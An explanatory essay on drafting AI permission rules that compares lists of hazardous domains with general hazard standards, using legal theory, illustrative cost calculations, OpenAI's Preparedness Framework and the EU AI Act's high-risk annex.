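# Listing Hazardous Domains or Setting a General Hazard Standard in AI Permission Rules

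## Permission rules for narrow AI and the exceptions they need

A permission regime for artificial intelligence is a set of rules that determines which AI systems people may build or use, and on what conditions. Some proposed regimes set lighter requirements for narrow systems, which a developer designs and trains for a fixed, limited range of tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the shapes of proteins. The rationale is that most of these systems are useful and few could do much damage, so licences and audits should apply mainly to systems that are more general and act more on their own. Under this kind of protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, a developer whose system meets stated conditions avoids the strictest duties or the harshest liability.

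The reasoning fails for some narrow systems. A model that can only do virology might still help somebody start a pandemic. A regime with a safe harbour for narrow systems therefore needs a carve-out, an exception that removes certain systems from the safe harbour because of the harm they could do. Drafters can define the carve-out with a domain list, which names the fields, uses or capabilities it covers, such as biological weapons, cyber offence and control of the power grid. They can instead use a general hazard standard, which covers any system able to cause harm of a stated severity, whatever its field. They can also combine the two.

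### Strict liability, safe harbours and tiers

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) works out a regime of this kind in enough detail to show where the exception has to go. His main target is artificial general intelligence, which he breaks into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He calls systems with only one or two of these properties tools, even when they are powerful, and he thinks the most acute danger comes from systems with high levels of all three.

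Liability is the quickest instrument in the proposal, because legislators can clarify who pays for harm before any agency has written detailed standards. Aguirre would have the law treat building and running a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability would then be strict, meaning the developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, meaning every responsible firm in the supply chain is liable and the firms divide the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and judges could halt dangerous training runs.

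A developer can avoid strict liability, and face ordinary fault-based liability instead, by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Weak means roughly below human expert level at the system's intended tasks. Passive means that the system, even after modest modification, has very limited ability to act or carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement. To claim this safe harbour, the developer must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it. Aguirre adds two further safe harbours, one for systems with guarantees of safety and control and one for systems that use little computing power.

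Regulation would follow more slowly, in five risk tiers. It would also take computing power into account, measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Tier | Which systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Potentially a safety case approved by national authorities, depending on risk and use |
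| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus required features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

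Aguirre gives a test for each kind of strength, and none of the tests depends on the subject the system works on. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots meet this test, but image classifiers do not. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks the developer never trained it for, and has a real ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best.

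### The missing virology model

A company could train a model on viral genomes and laboratory results until it answered questions about viruses as well as a leading specialist. The model would do nothing else, and it would act only when a person typed in a question. Among Aguirre's examples, it most resembles AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which he counts as strong in intelligence but not in generality. Like AlphaFold, the virology model would be strong in one property, so it would belong in RT-1 and its developer would have no obligations to meet before training it.

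At deployment, an authority might ask for a safety case "based on risk and use". That phrase is the only place in the tiers where the hazard of the subject could count, and the tiers give no test for it. The safety case would also come after the model is built. Aguirre himself warns against building systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe, because a finished system creates risks of leaks, theft and pressure to use it. This argument seems at least as strong for a virology model as for a general one, because a thief who wants a pathogen doesn't need the general model's other abilities.

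The limits on computing power do not close this gap either. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a specialised model can reach expert level far below any cap. The low-compute safe harbour widens the gap. Its threshold would be at most a tenth of the caps, and developers who claim it need only supply credible estimates of the computation, not a safety case. An adapted model's total includes the original model's training, which gives some protection. A virology model adapted from a giant general-purpose one could therefore lose this harbour, though the narrow and passive harbours would still be open to it.

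Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. A system that is strong in two properties falls into tier RT-2. Taken literally, the tiers would require the developer of a game-playing program to register before training it, but not the developer of the virology model.

Aguirre recognizes at least part of the problem in a footnote. He says that some especially risky uses should bring more scrutiny, and that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". He adds that the former US executive order on AI had some of this structure, referring to the 2023 order's lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

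The footnote is sensible, but it can't yet be applied as law. It gives no tier, and it could be drafted in two different ways. A legislator could treat "virology" as the first entry on a list of hazardous domains and add others, or treat "especially risky" as the operative words, with virology as an example, and write a general hazard standard. Aguirre's precedent for strict liability is closer to the list. He cites the law on transporting hazardous materials, which singles out explosives, petrol, poisons, infectious agents and radioactive waste. His tiers, however, depend on the properties of the AI system rather than the domain where it is used.

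Elsewhere, however, he wants definitions to be as crisp as possible for developments that the law should prohibit outright. For powerful systems that the law should only manage, he expects many grey areas and relies on strong institutions. An expert virology model presumably belongs with the managed systems, since vaccine researchers would want it. On that view, a somewhat vague exception is tolerable if a competent agency applies it.

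### Four systems

Virology is the easy case, because everybody thinks of it. Three other systems make the drafting harder.

The next example is an autonomous vulnerability finder, which searches code for flaws an attacker could exploit and tests them without waiting for instructions. If it works as well as a human expert, it is strong in autonomy and intelligence and falls in RT-2, which requires registration before training and audits before release. A finder that is worse than a good specialist but can examine code around the clock is strong only in autonomy and falls in RT-1, at least on a natural reading of Aguirre's test, which measures how well a system performs rather than how much work it does. A finder built from a general-purpose model with its other abilities left in place may be strong in all three properties, which would put it in RT-3. The narrow, expert version can still claim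 a safe harbour from strict liability even though its two strong properties put it in RT-2, because a safe harbour requires only that one property be missing.

A power grid controller, which balances supply and demand and switches lines in real time, also belongs in RT-2 if it acts on its own and matches human operators. A version that only advises the control room is passive and drops to RT-1. Aguirre says self-driving cars would keep the heavy regulation they already have but not face the enhanced liability, and the same logic would leave the grid controller mostly to the electricity regulator. Whether that is enough depends on whether the regulator's existing rules cover a failure that blacks out a continent.

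The last system plans large-scale climate interventions, such as where and when a fleet of aircraft should release reflective particles to cool the planet. The usual lists of hazardous domains don't include it. Suppose that it is narrow, matches the best climate scientists at this task, and hands its plan to people who decide how to use it. It is then strong in intelligence alone and belongs in RT-1 with AlphaFold. A bad plan, or one that a government follows for its own benefit, could disturb rainfall over whole regions. This danger is more speculative than that of engineered viruses, and a drafter might reasonably doubt that it deserves a carve-out today. That makes the planner a useful example, because any carve-out will face hazards that its drafters thought remote or did not think of.

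So before training, no duty applies to two of the four systems, the virology model and the climate planner, and the tiers don't distinguish them from a harmless protein predictor. The other two are in a higher tier because of their autonomy, and an expert-level trading bot would rank just as high.

### Rules, standards and how to compare them

Legal theorists describe the drafter's choice as one between rules and standards. A rule is a legal command whose content is mostly settled before anyone acts, such as "no one may train a model on the genomes of these forty viruses without a licence". A standard is a legal command whose content is mostly settled when somebody applies it to a case, such as "no one may release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass death". Domain lists tend to be rules and general hazard standards tend to be standards, but there are exceptions. A list entry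 that reads "biological risks" leaves nearly everything to whoever applies it, and a drafter can make a general standard more like a rule by specifying a number of deaths.

Both forms can cover harmless cases (over-inclusion) and miss harmful ones (under-inclusion). The tiers cover MuZero, for example, and a list entry for "virology" would cover a program that sorts hospital swabs into influenza and not influenza. A list of biology, cyber offence and grid control would miss the climate planner. A single rule can make both errors. In the discussion under *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cited the former US ban on assault weapons as a warning. The ban identified guns by model and by particular features, many of them cosmetic in the commenter's view, and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. This is a forum comment, not a study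 of the ban, but it illustrates how the features that are easy to write down may not be the ones that cause harm.

Legislators are already making these choices. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is a general hazard standard with a very high threshold. The bill would also ban systems with any of a list of "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An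 expert virology model could well fall under this list. The climate planner matches none of the characteristics that Roll Call named, and it probably escapes the general definition too, because it plans without executing anything. Combining a list with a general standard therefore does not by itself close the gap between them.

Small differences in wording can also change which systems a rule covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If Fortune's paraphrase of the later bill is exact, the bill leaves out systems that match human performance without exceeding it.

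Three tests help compare drafts. The first is predictability. A rule is predictable if a developer can tell whether the carve-out applies before spending money on training. Developers can easily check a list of forty viruses, but they will struggle to tell what a ban on "unreasonable risk" covers, at least until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a hazard and its coverage by binding law. The general standard has the advantage here because in principle it covers the climate planner on the day somebody builds one, while a list must first be amended. The wait can be long. Aguirre counts about three and a half years between the proposal of the European Union's AI Act and its entry into effect.

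The remaining test is resistance to redescription, which means presenting a system as belonging to another domain so that a list does not cover it. The company with the virology model can call it a vaccine-design assistant. The developer of the vulnerability finder can call it a quality-control tool for programmers, and that label is honest because the program does both jobs. A general standard is harder to evade this way, because renaming a system does not change the harm it could do. Its weakness is that it depends on an estimate of that harm, which a developer has a strong incentive to keep low and a regulator may be unable to check independently.

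## When a detailed rule is worth its cost and when a general standard is

A draft that does well on one of the three tests tends to do badly on another. Legal theorists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in more ordinary subjects such as park by-laws and the retirement of airline pilots. The usual economic answer is that a detailed rule is worth drafting when many similar cases will come up. That answer fits catastrophic hazards less well, because the cases that matter most are few and have little in common.

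### Vehicles in the park

Suppose a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) observed that the rule plainly covers a car, then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. General words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what Hart called a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction can't settle these cases, so somebody has to decide them, and deciding sensibly requires a view of what the rule ought to achieve.

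Hart later called this feature of language open texture, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Law has to refer to classes of people, acts and things, because no government can give each person separate directions. Hart described two handicaps of people who write rules for whole classes, relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. They don't know which cases will arise, and they haven't worked out what they would want in the cases they didn't imagine.

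A list entry for "virology models" clearly covers the expert virology model, which is in its core. A general protein model that somebody has fine-tuned on a few dozen viral sequences is in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the entry applies. Hart warned against settling such cases by picking out some features of the standard example and treating them as the definition. Under a rule against vehicles in a park, a judge who defines a vehicle as anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself will ban a child's electric car and admit an aeroplane.

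In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller replied that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. According to Frederick Schauer (2008), Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of the words fixes the core. Fuller then asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, yet it's hard to believe that the rule's makers wanted to keep it out. The same problem can arise with AI rules. A company that sells synthetic DNA might train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses to recognise and refuse orders for them. A ban on training with those genomes would clearly cover this model, although the model serves the ban's purpose.

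So a drafter who chooses a list still leaves decisions to somebody else. Brian Bix notes in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) that Hart counted this open texture as an advantage, because it lets people apply a rule reasonably to problems that its drafters could not have foreseen. The drafter therefore has to decide how much to settle in advance.

### Three kinds of precision

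Drafters are often told to make a rule more precise, which can mean several things. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), separates three qualities. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

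Diver's example is the American rule that barred pilots from flying commercial aircraft after they turned 60. Its presumed aim was to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them. Diver compares three ways to write such a rule, and each has a rough equivalent for the virology model.

| Version for pilots | Equivalent for a virology model | Main strength | Main weakness |
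|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after a sixtieth birthday | Nobody may train a model on the genomes of forty listed viruses without a licence | Transparency | Congruence |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass death | Congruence, at least on its face | Transparency |
| Nobody may fly whose combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other values appears in a set of tables | Nobody may release a model whose combination of training data, test scores and laboratory access appears in a set of tables | Transparency, and perhaps congruence | Accessibility |

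Judging these texts by their wording alone is risky. If every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the second version would be as transparent as the first, and field evidence from inspections suggests that officials can sometimes apply broad words consistently. The second version also looks simpler than it is, because its single judgement may require as many inquiries as the tables do.

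Diver describes an experiment that would measure all three qualities. A researcher asks a random sample of the rule's audience to apply the text to a series of hypothetical cases. How often they agree with each other measures transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. Diver considered these measures expensive proxies at best. Still, the drafter of an AI carve-out could run such an experiment with fifty developers and regulators, using the virology model, the vulnerability finder, the grid controller and the climate planner as the cases. This would cost little compared with litigating the text afterwards.

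Fixing one weakness in a rule or standard usually creates another. If the aviation regulator wants to exempt fit pilots over sixty, "reasonably healthy" is too vague, while "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age, alertness and experience to the "unreasonable risk" version helps only slightly unless the drafter also says how much each one counts. The same would be true of a general hazard standard that required regulators to consider an AI system's autonomy, training data and likely users.

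### Drafting once or deciding each time

Since no text can have all three qualities in full, the drafter needs a common measure for comparing drafts, and economists use cost. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as an economic choice, in which the best version costs society least, counting the harm from over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Diver loosely adapted their scheme into four headings.

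People obey a clear text more often because they can easily check it and see little point in trying to evade it, although a very long text can lose this advantage when nobody can find the relevant passage. Extra precision replaces enforcers' misreadings of vague words with the drafter's failures to foresee cases, and either kind of error can make a rule cover too much or too little. Making the rule also takes work, because somebody must gather the information and get the participants to agree. Sharp lines expose disagreements about values, so Diver expects legislatures and other bodies with many members to prefer vague wording. Applying the text takes work too, and every dispute over its meaning adds more.

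The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body for which Diver prepared a report on the subject, has generally favoured precision. It has urged agencies as different as the securities regulator and the parole commission to put their policies into rules. Diver concludes more cautiously that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule and that generalisations about it are suspect.

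Louis Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the choice generally depends on how often a question comes up. A rule typically takes more work to create, because somebody has to settle its content before anyone acts. A standard typically takes more work to use, because each person who wants to comply must work out what it requires, and so must each official who judges their conduct. The drafting is done once, while the work of using the law recurs. Kaplow compares this to buying wholesale or retail. If a thousand drivers a day need to know how fast they may go, it makes sense to settle the question once with a speed limit. Accidents caused by carelessness vary too much for a drafter to list them all, so courts decide them one at a time under the standard of negligence.

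Kaplow also separates when a rule is written from how detailed it is. The age limit for pilots is crude because it uses a single fact, not because it was written in advance. Diver's medical tables are also rules written in advance, and they might fit the purpose far better.

These arguments fit into one comparison. Let *F* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *n* the number of systems whose developers or regulators have to apply it, and *s* the saving per system in legal advice and adjudication. Let *E* be the expected cost of the rule's errors minus the expected cost of the standard's errors, counting both missed hazards and burdens on harmless systems. The rule is the better choice when

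*n* × *s* > *F* + *E*

and the two forms break even when *n* = (*F* + *E*) / *s*. If the standard makes the costlier mistakes, *E* is negative and the rule needs fewer cases to justify itself.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency can write either a detailed list of hazardous capabilities or a general hazard standard. The list costs 18 million dollars more to draft, because the agency must hire specialists, test models and hold hearings. It saves 80,000 dollars per system, because developers need shorter legal opinions and officials need shorter reviews. If errors cost the same in total under either text, the savings cover the extra drafting cost at 225 systems.

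Suppose the list misses some hazardous systems that the standard would cover. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10 billion dollars, so each adds 10 million dollars to the expected cost of the list.

| Systems | Hazardous systems missed by the list alone | Saving in advice and adjudication | Extra drafting cost | Extra expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0 | $18 million | $18 million | $0 | Even |
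| 400 | 0 | $32 million | $18 million | $0 | List ahead by $14 million |
| 400 | 1 | $32 million | $18 million | $10 million | List ahead by $4 million |
| 400 | 2 | $32 million | $18 million | $20 million | Standard ahead by $6 million |
| 475 | 2 | $38 million | $18 million | $20 million | Even |

One missed system cancels the savings on 125 ordinary ones. If the possible loss were 100 billion dollars instead of 10 billion, a list that missed two systems would break even only after 2,725 cases. For catastrophic hazards, legal fees and drafting budgets matter much less than which text leads to fewer serious errors.

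Unfortunately, nobody can measure the errors well either. With 400 systems and two misses, the two forms tie if the chance of disaster is 0.07 per cent per system. No regulator could reliably tell 0.07 per cent from 0.1 per cent for a kind of accident that has never happened. The calculation helps show which assumptions most affect the answer, but the 6 million dollar figure is unreliable.

### Standards make errors too

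The example favours the standard because it assumes that officials will recognise both hazardous systems and that recognising them will prevent the harm. The standard remains the better choice only if officials recognise each system more than 70 per cent of the time, which is difficult when the developer knows far more about the system than the regulator does. Kaplow's comparison also assumes that the relevant costs are public information. When a developer has private knowledge, a standard gives it more room to argue strategically.

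Vague law also burdens developers whose systems are harmless. Those who dislike risk keep well away from an uncertain boundary and may abandon useful work. In the example, the standard loses its advantage if uncertainty makes developers drop six projects that were each worth a million dollars to society. A safe harbour is meant to let harmless systems go ahead, so this burden is a strong reason to avoid a vague exception to it. Even if hazardous systems are rare, every developer who wants the safe harbour has to ask whether the carve-out applies to them. On Kaplow's reasoning, that volume favours a rule.

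The gravity of a hazard doesn't by itself favour a standard either. Diver argues that where misclassification does serious harm, sensible policymakers will choose formulas that are either highly flexible or highly intricate. The medical tables are intricate, and if experts understand a hazard well enough to write such tables, a long rule may lead to fewer mistakes than giving an official broad discretion. The case for a general standard is strongest for hazards that are grave, rare and unlike one another. The climate planner's hazards fit that description better than the virology model's, since virologists can name the pathogens that worry them most.

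Deterrence is another reason to write detailed rules. Kaplow points out that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to follow it than to follow a standard that gets its content only after they act. A judgment after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm, and no developer could pay the damages. Diver says that clear wording matters especially for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Training a small model on private servers seems at least as easy to hide.

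Criminal penalties make vague wording even harder to defend, at least in the United States. *Catalogs* (2015), by Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, describes two doctrines that restrict it. Courts strike down a criminal statute if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning, and when a prohibition has several plausible meanings, they adopt the narrowest. If a legislature attached prison terms to a bare phrase such as "catastrophic potential", courts could strike the statute down or read it narrowly. Clear rules, however, let a self-interested person see exactly how close to the line it is safe to go, so some tax theorists want a broad anti-abuse standard to back up the detailed tax code.

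In Diver's comparison of licences and prohibitions, policymakers tend to write looser criteria for granting licences than for banning conduct. Officials deciding on a licence have to make a prediction, often about something large and complicated, and the criteria guide them more than the public. The carve-out applies earlier, when developers work out whether they need approval at all. A developer who misjudges the approval criteria is refused and can revise the system, but one who wrongly concludes that the carve-out doesn't apply may never contact the regulator. This is a reason to make the carve-out the clearest part of the rule and leave more judgement to the approval stage.

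### Catalogs as a third form

Parchomovsky and Stein argue that the debate over rules and standards has overlooked what they call a catalog, a form that legislatures use all the time. A catalog names two or more examples and adds general words that let courts include others of the same kind. Their example is a law against leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. The named examples work like a rule, so no court may excuse a person who left a dog in the car, whatever the circumstances.

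A court interprets the general words by looking for what dogs and cats have in common. According to Parchomovsky and Stein, this is that people ordinarily keep them at home for company, entertainment or protection. The court may then add rabbits or hamsters, but not an alligator, even if the alligator suffers just as much, because deciding which animals deserve protection isn't the court's job. Any item a court adds has the same status as those the legislature named and gives later courts another example to reason from, so a catalog can grow without new legislation.

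Catalogs differ in how much they leave to judgement. The US Clean Air Act names nearly 200 hazardous pollutants and adds any unique chemical substance that contains a named chemical as part of its structure. A chemist can apply that general wording with almost no judgement. Other catalogs require more judgement but can still cover new technology. A federal law against possessing sexual images of children listed books, magazines, films and video tapes "or other matter", and an appeals court held that "other matter" covered computer disks and drives.

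A District of Columbia case, *Edwards v. United States* (1990), is less encouraging for anyone drafting an AI carve-out. The local law on armed assault listed pistols, knives, razors, false knuckles and similar objects, along with any "other dangerous or deadly weapon". A man had struck his wife's head against a toilet bowl. The court held that the bowl was not a dangerous weapon, because none of the listed examples was a stationary object, though it accepted that a fixed bowl could injure her as seriously as a detached one. Parchomovsky and Stein think the catalog worked as it should, and they say a pure policy analysis would have led to the opposite result.

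An unlisted case can be as dangerous as the listed ones and still fall outside a catalog. Suppose a carve-out names "biological weapons, cyber offence and similar hazards". Because both examples are means of attack, a court could reasonably read "similar hazards" as covering only other means of attack. The climate planner would then fall outside, however much damage it could do, and so might a grid controller that fails by accident. The examples determine much of what the general words can cover, so a drafter who wants to include accidents needs to list at least one.

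Parchomovsky and Stein's theory has a weakness. They want courts to find a common denominator, but they explain the method through Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a category may share no single feature. Chess, roulette and ring-around-the-rosy, for example, are all games but share no single property. This matters little for dogs and cats because they are so alike. But AI hazards may resemble one another only in overlapping ways, in which case two competent courts could extend the same catalog differently.

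The earlier figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose that a catalog costs as much to draft as the list, although Parchomovsky and Stein would expect it to cost less. Suppose also that it keeps the full saving for 380 of the 400 systems and saves nothing on the 20 near its edges. If its general words cover one of the two hazardous systems that the list missed, the catalog beats the general standard by 2.4 million dollars. If they cover neither, it trails the standard by 7.6 million dollars and does worse than the plain list.

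### Starting with principles for frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that drafters of frontier AI regulation don't have to choose one form forever. By frontier AI, they mean highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They contrast high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a prescribed protocol. Rules are often criticised for going out of date quickly, and they add that rules can also encourage box-ticking. Principles suit a regulator that isn't yet sure which behaviour would best serve its objective. They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum and expect the right position to differ from one requirement to the next.

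"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that policymakers start mainly with principles and write rules for some requirements where that is already possible. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulatory capacity. Over time, the regime should probably become more rule-based.

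The advice rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
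- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are doubtful. Two of them already weigh against relying on principles, because if developers' incentives are poor and regulators know little, a broad principle gives discretion to the companies that have reason to misuse it. The recommendation therefore depends on oversight and regulatory capacity, and a government that adopted only the principles would be following a different and much weaker plan.

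The proposal also concerns what developers of general-purpose systems must do, not which narrow systems a carve-out should cover. The last assumption seems the least likely to hold for narrow systems. A large AI company can employ lawyers to follow an evolving standard, but a narrow virology model might come from a university laboratory or a ten-person firm, for whom another 80,000 dollars in advice could end the project. The assumption that risks are poorly understood fits the climate planner well but known pathogens less well.

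Moving gradually towards rules makes economic sense for a carve-out. Each decision under a general standard gives the regulator some of the information it would otherwise have to buy before writing a list. If earlier decisions reduced the extra drafting cost in the example from 18 million to 8 million dollars, the list would be 4 million dollars better than the standard, even though it still missed two hazardous systems. But the regulator can learn this way only if it decides enough cases, and it will see very few involving the rarest hazards.

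## Writing a list of hazardous domains

A regulator has to write the first list even if it has decided few cases. The drafter needs a reason for including each hazard, and must then decide what kind of thing each entry should name, how narrowly to describe it, and what to exclude.

### Choosing the hazards

AI companies already keep lists like this for their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI chose them as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also wanted the list to be short and the categories to suit the specialists who would write the tests. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new categories.

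The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added explicit tests for admission. OpenAI now tracks a capability, which means measuring it and preparing safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
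3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible would undo it.

OpenAI can make a capability a "research category" if it does not meet the new criteria for the list but still worries the company. OpenAI studies these capabilities but sets no danger thresholds for them. The new criteria changed the list considerably.

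| Category in 2023 | Position since April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Chemical and biological | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication now research categories | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; the threat models for the other two are immature |
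| Persuasion | Removed | Does not fit the criteria, and many of the remedies lie with society |

The nuclear decision shows a problem with the second criterion. OpenAI thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones and gave them priority in its research, yet moved both off the main list, largely because of what it could not study. That may be reasonable for a company without access to the secrets, but a government has access, and a legislature that copied the criterion would leave hazards off its list because nobody had built a test for them. It would do better to use the other criteria to decide whether to list a hazard, and measurability to decide how the entry works.

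Persuasion was more contentious, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out its removal. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. It covered "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. So the company treats manipulation as a serious risk for one purpose and leaves it out for another. Both lists could be right, but the choice depends on more than the facts about the hazard.

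The criteria also fit the four example systems unevenly. The virology model and the vulnerability finder meet all five fairly clearly. The climate planner probably fails on measurability, and perhaps on the last criterion too, since a government could ground the aircraft. The grid controller fits badly because its main danger is that it might do its job badly, whereas OpenAI's criteria are meant to identify models that are dangerously capable. A blackout isn't "net new" either, because operators and ordinary software can already cause one. Criteria for dangerous capability will miss infrastructure altogether unless they are supplemented with criteria for dangerous dependence.

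OpenAI is revising the 2025 version of its framework. In that version, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels, which requires safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, still rated the model under the framework and described Critical in terms close to the 2025 wording.

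A domain can be listed for years without effect if its threshold is too high. In 2023, one criterion for a Critical cyber rating was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could ever meet. The 2025 text lowered this to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

### What an entry names

A drafter who wants to cover the virology model can write at least five kinds of entry. An entry can name a field, such as "virology", or a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known pathogen. OpenAI words its entries roughly this second way. An entry can also name a use ("for designing viruses") or a controlled object ("trained on the genomes of forty listed viruses"). Finally, it can set a technical parameter, such as the 2023 US executive order's threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, which is a thousandth of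 its general threshold.

How a list defines an entry affects when a developer can know whether it applies. Developers know their field, training data and approximate computing budget before they start, but they can usually confirm a capability only by testing the finished model. Capabilities are still the criterion most closely tied to the harm. A definition based on use is easy to write but depends on somebody's intentions, which can change after the sale.

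The European Union chose uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), better known as the AI Act, imposes its heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, and *Annex III* lists many of these under eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
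- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that a system is high-risk under this annex if somebody uses it in a listed area for one of the purposes specified there. Software that marks exams is therefore covered, but software that only plans the school timetable is not, even though both are used in education, a listed area.

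The critical infrastructure entry is the closest to what a catastrophic carve-out would cover. It applies to AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says these systems are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

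However, "safety component" is a strange test for the grid controller. The same recital describes such components as protecting infrastructure or people while being "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits that description, but a controller that balances supply and demand doesn't, because the grid can't run without that balancing. Under this description, the Act would treat the control room's fire alarm as high-risk but not the software that runs the network.

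The definition in the Act is broader, and legislators revised it in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers a component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience don't qualify, but a further paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This last provision probably covers the grid controller, whatever its maker calls it. Legislators said they were worried that the old wording covered too many harmless systems, but this provision depends on someone's estimate of what would happen if a system failed, which makes it a small general standard inside a list entry.

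The 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, so the list has had little testing in practice. Even fairly specific entries have needed further explanation, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives area by area.

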